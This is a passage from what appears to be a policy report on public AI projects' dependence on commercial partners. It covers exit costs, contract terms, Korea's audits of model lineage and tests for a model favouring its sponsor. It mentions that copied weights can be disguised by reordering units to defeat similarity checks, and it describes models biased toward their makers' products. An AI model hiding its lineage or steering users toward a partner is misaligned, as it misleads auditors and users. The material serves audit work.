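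Google's repeat of OLMo 3's pretraining suggests that training code can be made portable, meaning that it runs on other suppliers' chips with few changes. Lee and colleagues found similar evidence in llama.cpp, which runs finished models. Two of Nvidia's competitors, AMD and Moore Threads, made their chips work with it largely by adding thin layers of code that translate instructions written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. But running a finished model is much easier than training one across thousands of chips. Code also becomes less portable over time, as engineers tune it for the machine they have. A clause requiring portable code will do little unless the project regularly tests the code on different hardware.

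### Staying free to work with others

A non-exclusivity clause lets the project buy compute from other companies and offer its model through them, but a spending commitment can make the clause almost useless. If a project has $25 million a year for compute and promises $22 million of it to one cloud company, it has only $3 million left for other suppliers. The contract should therefore limit the minimum amount the project must spend with its partner. It should also rule out any duty, like the one FTC staff found, to keep the models on the partner's cloud comparable to those the project offers itself.

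A second supplier makes it easier for the project to use its freedom to leave its partner. The project might do a twentieth of its work on another cloud, so that its staff know the system and have a contract they can expand. This takes staff time and may cost the project part of a volume discount. It also gives less protection if both clouds rent out Nvidia chips, because a shortage would affect both.

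Publication rights let the project release its results without the partner's approval, including results that make the partner's products look bad. The partner can reasonably ask for a few weeks to check a paper for trade secrets. But it can still block publication if the review has no deadline, or if the contract defines "confidential information" so broadly that it includes how fast a chip runs. The partner's standard terms may also override these rights. Some software companies, including Oracle, have banned customers from publishing speed tests without permission. These bans are known as DeWitt clauses, after a researcher whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

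### Notice, staff and secrecy

A notice period obliges the partner to keep supplying compute for some months after it decides to leave. The notice period fails if the project needs more time to move, or if the partner can reduce the supply in the meantime. Public bodies often need longer than companies because they must hold a tender before choosing a new supplier.

Limits on hiring are the weakest of these terms. A partner can promise not to recruit the project's staff for a year or two, but the promise doesn't bind other companies, such as Microsoft in Ai2's case. These promises can also be unfair to employees. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from changing jobs, and American competition authorities treat some no-hire agreements between employers as illegal. A project would probably gain more from making sure at least two people understand each important component.

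If the project publishes the contract, outsiders can check whether it contains any of these terms. But a published contract can be incomplete. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says its contract with the data company Palantir is publicly available, yet 60 members of the UK Parliament signed a motion calling for "full, unredacted versions" of the health department's agreements. A better rule would let the company withhold prices for a limited time and require it to disclose everything else, including later amendments.

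### What would leaving cost?

An exit test estimates what a project would lose, and for how long, if its partner left tomorrow. A hypothetical project spends $50 million a year, half of it as compute from a partner. Its code works only on the partner's system, so moving takes six months. During that time, the project has to buy $12.5 million of replacement compute and pay engineers $3 million to adapt the code, for a total of $15.5 million, or 31% of a year's budget.

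With portable code, the same project might need only two months and $1 million of engineering. Two months of compute costs about $4.2 million, so the total is $5.2 million, or about 10%. A notice period reduces both figures, because the partner keeps supplying compute while the engineers work.

| Invented case | Replacement compute | Adapting the code | Total | Share of annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
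| Code tied to the partner, no notice | $12.5 million | $3 million | $15.5 million | 31% |
| Code tied to the partner, six months' notice | None | $3 million | $3 million | 6% |
| Portable code, no notice | $4.2 million | $1 million | $5.2 million | 10% |
| Portable code, two months' notice | None | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |

In this example, six months' notice saves more than portable code does. It costs the partner little to promise if it doesn't expect to leave, so a project should ask for it even when it can't get much else. (The table leaves out the cost of test runs on the new machines.)

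The result depends heavily on how long the move takes. OpenAI's transfer to Microsoft's cloud was apparently still under way after 17 months. If the hypothetical project's move took 17 months without notice, the project would pay about $38 million, or 77% of its annual budget.

The figures in the table also hold only if a new supplier takes over on the old terms once the move is finished. If the partner was donating the compute and nobody replaces the gift, the project has to find $25 million in the first year, because portable code makes it quicker to change suppliers but doesn't reduce that sum. The first-year total would then be $28 million with tied code and $26 million with portable code. A board should therefore compare the cost of leaving with the cash it holds in reserve. In this project only half the budget is cash, so a $15.5 million bill would use up 62% of that cash.

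Governments can also force a project to leave its partner. In 2026 the European Commission proposed barring Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the EU's most sensitive government contracts, according to Hajdari in *Public ownership of AI?*. A project with such a contract might have to leave one of these companies even if both sides were happy to continue.

### Does an open licence protect the project?

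If a project publishes its weights, code and data under a permissive licence, another university can continue the work even if the project closes. Neither the partner nor a later government can prevent this. For a project with little bargaining power, an open licence is probably the best single protection, because it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise after a dispute.

But the licence gives the partner the same rights as everyone else, and a large company is often better placed to use them. It can sell the model through its own cloud without paying the project or contributing to the next version. A supplier can also gain from other people's work, as Nvidia has from llama.cpp, where outside contributors have made its chips more useful. Lee and colleagues counted roughly 800 accepted changes to the part of the program that runs on Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as for any other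 chipmaker. Nvidia's engineers made only a minority of these changes, and the core team, other companies and individuals made the rest.

Companies that release open-weight models did even less to help people run them. Among 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, at least half of the owners had contributed no code for their own models.

Nvidia was much more active in llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, an open standard meant to work with any company's graphics chips. It made about half of the changes to that code by 2026, up from almost none before late 2024. One of its engineers added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have. The code is still open and the change probably helped many users, but the open licence didn't stop Nvidia from steering a shared tool towards its own products.

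Control over distribution can also stay concentrated. Even people who run models at home with llama.cpp often rely on Hugging Face, whose engineers helped build the program's tools for downloading and converting models from the company's site.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources to explain how people can benefit from an open dataset without contributing to its upkeep. Copying a dataset doesn't leave less of it for others, but someone has to document, host and maintain it. A public project can't make every user contribute without giving up its open licence, but it can use a separate contract to ask its commercial partner for more, such as a payment for each request the partner serves or some of its engineers' time.

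### Conditions attached to public money

Governments can put terms like these into every grant, so that each project doesn't have to negotiate them itself. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, define a condition as something a company has to do in return for public support, beyond the activity the support pays for. If a government pays a cloud company for GPU hours, a requirement to let researchers take their data elsewhere free of charge would count as a condition, but providing the hours would not.

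Mazzucato and Rodrik classify conditions by asking:

- What should the company do: provide affordable access, work towards a social goal, share its profits or reinvest them?
- Are the terms fixed or open to negotiation?
- How do the public and the company share losses and gains?
- Who measures whether the company has complied, and how?

Mazzucato and Rodrik's list of common aims doesn't include being able to leave the company, although access comes close because it depends partly on intellectual property. Venugopalan, who reviewed the 2026 version of their paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, concludes from its case studies that conditions work when they are clear and governments can monitor and enforce them. In one case, the University of Oxford's partnership with AstraZeneca, which included a non-profit condition, supplied 2.6 billion doses of Covid vaccine to 170 countries. In another,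 political favouritism undermined a scheme of regional subsidies in Italy. Mazzucato and Rodrik chose the cases to show the variety of conditions and didn't measure the conditions' effects, so Venugopalan's conclusion is plausible but not well tested.

A clear condition can still be too weak. The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four companies €1 million and eight million computing hours in 2025. Tarkowski and Sieker report that the winners had 12 months either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A company could therefore publish a paper and keep the weights private. Even if it released them, the licence would prevent other companies from hosting the model commercially.

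The United States has a much stronger right over inventions made with federal money, but it has never used it. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can keep the patents on such inventions, and most do so when an invention is useful, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, is Congress's auditor.) In return, the agency that paid for the research can "march in" and require the owner to license the patent to someone else. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. It needs one of four grounds:

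- The owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use.
- The owner isn't meeting a health or safety need.
- The owner isn't meeting federal requirements for public use.
- The owner or licensee hasn't met the rules on manufacturing in the United States.

GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that agencies have received about a dozen requests to march in and have refused them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. The health department replied in 2023 that the drug was already widely available. It also doubted that marching in would lower the price, because the process is slow and the patents had little time left. Later that year, a federal agency published draft guidance that would have let officials consider price. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it, but two years later the agency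 had no date for finishing the guidance.

A right can have some effect even if nobody uses it. Several people told the GAO that the threat of marching in encourages owners to put inventions to use. After more than four decades of refusals, that threat is probably weak.

March-in rights are meant to make sure the public benefits from research, but they can also help a government punish a public-interest institution. In August 2025, during the Trump administration's wider dispute with Harvard, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick moved to march in on the university's patents, AIP reports. Patent attorney Brian O'Shaughnessy told Higher Ed Dive that carrying out the threat would set an "unfortunate precedent".

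March-in rights cover only patented inventions, and developers rarely patent weights or training data. A funder that wants a similar right over an AI model has to write it into the grant. For example, if the partner stops supporting the model or breaches the mandate, a named public body could take over the weights, checkpoints and code and license them to another developer. The grant should list the events that trigger the right and leave the decision to a body at arm's length from ministers, so that a minister can't use the right as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

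### The break clause in the NHS's Palantir contract

Palantir runs the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which connects patient and hospital data across the English health service. The 2023 contract could last seven years and cost up to £330 million. In principle, it gave the NHS a good opportunity to leave, because NHS England committed itself to only the first three years, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. The award notice, Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), gives a value of £182 million and an end date of 15 February 2027.

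As the date approached, Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, warned that using the break clause would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). In June, Chi Onwurah's committee of MPs called for an exit because it considered the public sector's reliance on Palantir an unacceptable weakness, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*. BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reported that the government was by then reviewing the whole contract.

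On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination". The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. It wants the replacement to use open standards, but Frith didn't say whether Palantir could bid. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) objects that ministers could have ended the contract immediately.

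The NHS had the right to leave, but it had left itself very little time. If a tender takes 18 months, it needed to start one by August 2025 to have a new supplier by February 2027. When Frith spoke, it had three months left. Palantir had an obvious interest in warning about patient care, but the warning may well have been correct, because hospitals were using the platform and nothing was ready to replace it.

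The new timetable is also tight. A tender that starts in October 2027 and takes 18 months would finish in April 2029, after the two-year extension runs out, and hospitals would still have to move their data. The NHS could then use one of its one-year options. To avoid a similar overrun, a public AI project should count back from the break date to work out when a tender must start, and put that date in the contract.

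The longer a public body waits to leave a supplier, the easier it becomes to justify not holding a competition. The UK's Ministry of Defence gave Palantir one contract without competition. In a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, it explained that only Palantir could license and fully support the ministry's existing system, and that a new supplier would have to rebuild it. UK law allows direct awards when changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. A ministry that fails to insist on portability may therefore later have a legal reason to keep the same supplier.

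### Does a public shareholding bring control?

A government can also pay for part of the infrastructure or buy part of the company. The EU plans up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. A €20 billion fund is expected to cover about a third of each site's capital cost, and private investors most of the rest. Tarkowski and Sieker criticise the plan for having no clear public mandate. One EU strategy seems to be based on the assumption that a few large labs will use the sites to train enormous models, while another describes them as shared infrastructure for many kinds of users.

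A public funder that pays a third of the cost may not get a third of the votes, and even that share would give it limited control. In France, shareholders with more than a third of the votes can block changes to a company's statutes but can't appoint its directors by themselves. For a public model, guaranteed computing time would probably be more useful than those votes. Tarkowski and Sieker want the gigafactories to serve many clients, store open models and datasets permanently, and run models for the public. A funding agreement could require all of this even if the EU owned no shares.

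In the United States, the 2026 debate has been about owning the AI companies themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and put the proceeds into a public wealth fund. He wants half because it would give the public power over decisions as well as income, whereas a smaller stake might bring only income. Hajdari reports that Sam Altman told Sanders he supported the general idea but not a 50% stake. President Trump also spoke of making Americans "partners" in AI.

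The US government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion in 2025, shows how little control a shareholding can bring. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In exchange for these shares, the government also gave up the profit-sharing and repayment conditions on an earlier grant, according to Intel.

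Control of a company depends more on the rights attached to shares than on the number held. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director through its special shares, even though it owns a minority of the company. A government could ask for similar shares, or for a veto over a few decisions such as moving the model's weights abroad or ending public access.

A large stake would also give the government a reason to protect the company's profits. If a public wealth fund owned half of OpenAI, the fund would lose money whenever people switched from ChatGPT to a free public model. The government would receive the fund's income and would also decide how much to spend on that model.

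## How can a model be tested for dependence on another company's model?

South Korea has carried out the fullest known check on where public-interest models come from. In its national programme, known as Dokpamo, companies build the models, and the government lends them GPUs, provides data and compares the results about every six months. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) puts the budget at 1.46 trillion won, or about $1.1 billion. The models were meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

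The ministry wanted models that Korea could keep running and improving even if a foreign company raised its prices or withdrew a licence. It therefore made a model's lineage a condition of staying in the programme.

### Korea's rule and Naver's exclusion

The call for proposals defined an independent model as one that a Korean team had designed and pretrained itself, not a foreign model with extra training. According to Digital Today, the ministry assessed this from three perspectives:

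- Technical: a team can use open-source designs, but it has to initialise the weights and train them itself. Initialising means setting the weights to fresh starting values, usually random ones, which removes anything an earlier developer's training put there.
- Policy: the team must be able to develop and run the model in any situation, without licence restrictions or outside control.
- Ethical: the team must credit what it borrowed and comply with the licences.

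Ten outside experts read each team's technical report and its training logs, which are the records that software keeps while a model trains.

Naver Cloud's model handles images with a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), states that the encoder uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, but the section on the encoder doesn't give the source of the encoder's weights. Outside developers compared the weights with Qwen's, and Naver then acknowledged that it had adapted an encoder from the Qwen family.

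On 15 January 2026 the ministry excluded Naver Cloud, although its score was high enough to go through. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Naver had used the encoder's weights "as they were" (The Asia Business Daily, *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria*, 2026). That wasn't quite accurate, since Naver's report describes training the encoder further on Korean landmarks and text. But the rule required Naver to start from fresh weights, and it hadn't done so.

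Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a minor part of the project. The ministry disregarded this because the explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that Naver accepted the decision.

The experts also criticised Upstage for failing to credit open-source models, and SK Telecom faced similar criticism. The criticism counted in their scores but didn't disqualify them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). It seems reasonable to treat borrowed weights as more serious than missing credits. But the ministry promised detailed guidance on what "from scratch" meant only after excluding a team for breaking that rule.

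### How to compare two sets of weights

Anyone who has the weights of two models with the same design can list them in the same order and calculate their cosine similarity. For two lists, *a* and *b*, of *n* numbers each, the formula is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4). It is 0 if the lists have nothing in common by this measure, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1), and −1 if they are exact opposites.

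Suppose each list contains a million random numbers with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1. Each product in the top line is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products mostly cancel out, typically leaving about √1,000,000, or 1,000. The bottom line is about 1,000 × 1,000, or a million. Unrelated lists therefore score close to 0, with a typical deviation of 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.001. For lists of n numbers, the typical deviation is 1/√n.

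Lee reports a similarity of 0.9951 between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. For lists of a million numbers, that is almost 1,000 times the typical deviation from zero for unrelated lists, so chance can't explain the similarity.

Similar training is also a poor explanation for the score. A neural network can do the same job with its internal units in a huge number of different orders, and two teams that start from different random weights would arrive at the same order only by chance. The score is therefore strong evidence of a shared origin. It is also consistent with Naver's account of further training. If the changes were in directions unrelated to the original weights, a score of 0.9951 would mean that the overall size of the changes was about a tenth that of the original weights.

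### The false alarm over Upstage's Solar model

Just before the Naver dispute, someone suggested that Upstage had copied its model, Solar Open 100B, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence included a high similarity between the two models' layer norm weights, small sets of weights that rescale the numbers passing from one part of a model to the next.

Developers usually set every layer norm weight to 1 before training, instead of choosing random values around 0. If training changes the weights only a little, two unrelated models will both have layer norm weights near 1, and almost every product in the top line of the formula will be positive. If the weights in both models vary around 1 with a typical deviation of *s*, and the variations are unrelated, the cosine similarity is about 1 ÷ (1 + s²). With a deviation of 0.1, the similarity is about 0.99, even though neither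 team has copied anything.

An auditor can avoid this mistake by subtracting each list's average before calculating the similarity. This gives the Pearson correlation, which would be close to 0 for the two unrelated lists in this example. The developers who examined Naver's encoder reported a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%, so a shared starting value of 1 can't explain their result.

Upstage answered the accusation at a public session on 2 January. It presented its training logs and checkpoints, which showed the model developing from random weights. The accuser apologised and accepted that layer norm values alone couldn't support the conclusion.

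Training logs and checkpoints are better evidence of a model's origin than a similarity score, which can only test for copying from a model that someone already suspects was the source. The developer supplies these records and could in theory falsify them, but a convincing series of checkpoints leading from random numbers to a working model would be hard to invent.

### The second round

The start-up Motif Technologies joined the programme through an extra selection after the first round. Five of the eight judges for that selection had already served on earlier panels, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. In August 2026 the ministry scored the four remaining teams out of 100.

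Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, were worth 40 points. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several international benchmarks, accounted for 25 of these, and a Korean government agency's tests for the other 15. Ten outside experts awarded 35 points and separately checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. Users awarded the last 25, with up to 15 from the heads of 49 AI start-ups and up to 10 from a panel of citizens, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. The ministry picked 200 citizens at random, with quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part.

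Motif had the best result on the international index. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that its score of 47 ranked tenth in the world and was the highest from any country except the United States and China. But Motif came last overall and left the programme. The totals below come from Kim (2026) and the user scores from 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. The first column is the total minus the user score.

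| Team | Benchmarks and experts (out of 75) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 51.5 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 51.8 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 50.1 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 51.7 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The user scores decided the result. Without them, Motif would have come second and LG last. Users also knew which company had made each model, so some may have favoured familiar names. Upstage, also a start-up, did nearly as well with users as LG, which suggests that fame wasn't the whole explanation. The ministry could measure the effect of the names by hiding them from half of the users and comparing the two groups' scores.

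The government rejected Motif's formal objection in September (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). The ministry and the remaining teams have since discussed hiding company names in the third round, although the ministry had earlier argued that users could identify a model from its answers anyway. On 26 November the head of the agency that runs the evaluations said only that it was still working on criteria that every team could accept (이, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*).

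The ministry plans to make its final selection of two teams in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won programme for more advanced models is due to begin the following month. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University, quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), expects public bodies to prefer the more advanced model if the second programme succeeds.

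### Does origin matter if the licence is open?

Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thinks the ministry has put too much weight on building from scratch. "What matters is the rights relationship," he told Digital Today. On this view, a country has enough control over a model if it can legally modify and run it independently. In the same article, Seong-yeop Lee called the ministry's decision on Naver predictable. He said the programme must not carry a risk of technological dependence, because its models are meant for core national infrastructure.

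The Naver case partly supports Kyung-jeon Lee's argument. The ministry accepted that the borrowed encoders had no licensing problem, so Naver could probably have kept using its copy whatever Alibaba did next. Naver also built a replacement fairly quickly. In June 2026, NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) announced a vision encoder with about 637 million weights, which the company had trained from a random start and used in a new, smaller model. An exit test in January would probably have shown a modest dependence on the Qwen encoder.

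A licence to modify an encoder doesn't give a team the skill to make one. Naver's engineers now have that skill, and the ministry's decision may have encouraged them to acquire it. Naver's new encoder also did much better on the company's Korean image tests than two foreign encoders, which scored close to zero. That suggests a model's origin can affect how well it serves the public, although Naver chose the tests and neither foreign encoder was Qwen's.

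The right test depends on the project's mandate. If a government is paying to develop the ability to build models, it makes sense to require weights trained from scratch. If it mainly wants a service that no foreign company can switch off, it should check the licence and estimate the cost of replacing each borrowed part. SEA-LION would fail Korea's rule because it adapts other developers' base models, but it can still serve Southeast Asian languages.

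### What a comparison of weights misses

A model can depend on another company's model without containing any of its weights. According to Naver's technical report, the team adapted a small Qwen model to score Korean documents for quality and used the scores to filter the training data. An Alibaba model therefore affected which data Naver's language model learned from, much as a Qwen-based classifier did for Apertus. This dependence attracted much less attention than the encoder, and Ryu's stated reasons for excluding Naver concerned only the encoders.

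Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model can pick up the other's style, mistakes and refusals, but if it started from random weights, a cosine test will not detect this. Auditors can look for unusual errors that both models make, or for answers in which the new model identifies itself by the other's name. Neither sign is conclusive, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot text, and a team may have collected some by accident.

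A developer could hide copied weights by rearranging them. Reordering the units in one layer, and adjusting the next layer to match, leaves the model's answers unchanged but can bring the cosine similarity between its weights and the original model's close to 0. An auditor who suspects this has to match up the two models' units before comparing their weights.

Motif's case shows how little outsiders may be able to learn about training data. AfterQuery, an American company that sells data and training methods for improving AI models, called itself the "sole data partner" for Motif's model, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*. Critics suspected Motif of training the model to score well on particular benchmarks. Motif's chief executive replied that the company had bought the data to make the model better at practical tasks, which naturally raised its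 scores too.

The ministry reported that Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, an industry source told 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. Answers alone can't show which data a company bought or how it used them.

Openness indexes can help auditors identify what they can examine. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) rates more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation and licences. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023 by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, rates companies' disclosures against 100 indicators.

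For a lineage audit, a few entries in an index matter more than the total score. Published weights allow a cosine test, and checkpoints and logs allow the kind of check that cleared Upstage. To find borrowed labels or distilled answers, an auditor needs the training data and a description of how the team produced it. An index records whether a developer has published these materials, but someone still has to check that they are accurate and complete. A high score also doesn't mean a model is independent, since a team can fully document its reliance on a partner.

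### Testing for favouritism towards a partner

A model that doesn't derive from any other company's model could still favour the company that pays for it. An auditor can test for this with paired prompts, which are two versions of a question that are identical except that the company names are swapped.

Suppose a public model's partner is a cloud company called Northcloud, whose main rival is Eastcloud (both are invented). The auditor writes 200 questions that each ask the model to recommend one of two offers. In one example, a library needs to store its scanned newspapers, and offer A is cheaper while offer B is faster. In one version of the question, Northcloud makes offer A and Eastcloud makes offer B, and in the other version the names are swapped.

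| The model's two recommendations | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same offer both times, whoever makes it | 140 |
| Northcloud both times | 42 |
| Eastcloud both times | 18 |

In the 140 pairs where the model chose the same offer twice, the names made no difference. This group would also include pairs where the model picked whichever offer came first, because the offers stayed in the same order. In the other 60 pairs, the model chose the same company both times. If it had no preference between the companies, it would choose each in about 30 of these pairs, with a typical deviation of about 4. It chose Northcloud in 42, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in only about three of 1,000 tests. Over all 400 answers, the model recommended Northcloud 56% of the time and Eastcloud 44%.

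This would be good evidence of favouritism but not of its cause, since Northcloud may simply get more praise on the web. The auditor should therefore put the same questions to a similar model with no connection to Northcloud, and to a version of the public model from before the partnership. If both models favour Northcloud just as much, the partnership probably isn't responsible.

Researchers have already found biases of this kind in commercial models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test models from five companies for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products. It concluded that some companies had explicitly designed their models to do this, though that is hard to establish from the models' answers alone. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) found that language models tended to associate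 global brands with positive qualities and local brands with negative ones. A public model could therefore favour a large partner even if nobody at the company had asked for it.

Bias can also affect the audit itself if another model scores the answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own text above other text that people judged to be equally good. An auditor should avoid using the partner's model as the judge, and should have people check a sample of the judge's scores.

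Besides checking the model's recommendations, an auditor could ask it to summarise a lawsuit against a cloud company, repeat the request with another company's name, and compare how often the model refuses or plays down the accusations. The auditor could also ask programming questions that don't name any company and count how often the model's code relies on the partner's cloud.

If the partner also hosts the model, the auditor should run the whole test twice, once on the published weights and once on the partner's service. A host can add hidden instructions to every request, and these don't appear in the weights. If only the hosted version favours Northcloud, the project should ask to see those instructions before it considers retraining the model.

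## When is an outside reviewer independent of the company under review?

An auditor who finds that a public model favours its commercial partner must be free to publish the result. If the partner chose the auditor and may hire one again next year, the auditor has a reason to play down the finding. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of factory pollution in India, where four economists and a regulator changed the auditors' incentives at some factories but not others.

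### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the firm.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike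 off firms that filed false reports.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
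- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks. They visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports the reduction as 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

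Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm reported more honestly at plants where the pool paid than at plants that had hired it themselves. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each one depends on the others. With random assignment, an audit firm gains nothing from a reputation for leniency, but a plant could still bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Back-checks make a bribe riskier to accept, though they would do less good by themselves if lenient firms still got more work.

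The results apply only partly to AI. A back-check requires a measurement that a second team can repeat. The paired-prompt test for favouritism qualifies, because another auditor could rerun a fifth of the questions. It is much harder to check a judgement about whether a partner's money has changed a project's priorities. Gujarat also had dozens of certified firms to choose from, while few organisations can examine a large model in depth. And factories had a reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

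### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015. Together they tested Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's kidneys may be failing. The Royal Free gave DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients for the tests. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer in April 2016.

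DeepMind had set up a health division, DeepMind Health, that February, and at the same time announced a panel of nine unpaid outsiders, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to review the division's work. DeepMind chose the members but gave them unusual freedom. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said its members had signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They had their own secretariat and set their own agenda. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on any expert without its approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

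The panel used these powers to pay for a legal opinion and for security tests, which found some minor weaknesses that DeepMind then addressed. It also urged DeepMind to publish its contracts with hospitals, and DeepMind put the next two on its website.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, announced its own findings in July 2017, a day before the panel's first report came out. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital trust had broken the law, partly because it hadn't adequately told patients how it would use their data. The ICO asked the trust to commission an audit, which the commissioner could publish. The law firm Linklaters later carried out the audit and found that the hospital's current use of Streams was lawful, but recommended improvements.

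The panel couldn't have prevented the data transfer, which began before the panel existed. Its lawyer also agreed with the ICO that DeepMind had been processing the data on the hospital's behalf. But the panel could only offer an opinion, whereas the ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that it had agreed on new terms with DeepMind that year. Members would receive £6,157 a year, because unpaid work wasn't sustainable as the workload grew. They would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and a DeepMind executive would have the final decision on new members. The payment and notice period seem reasonable. The power over appointments is more worrying, because a company can use it to replace critical members gradually without dismissing any of them.

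In its 2018 report, the panel also asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. The panel recommended finding ways to make such promises hold even if the leader changed or the owner decided otherwise. Five months later, DeepMind announced that Google would take over the health unit, and Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up. DeepMind said the panel had suited a British company but was unlikely to suit a global one. The health team formally joined Google in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019).

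The panel was therefore being closed just as the question it had raised about Alphabet became urgent. There is no sign that Google moved the unit to get rid of its reviewers. But DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, so no outside body had to approve its closure.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

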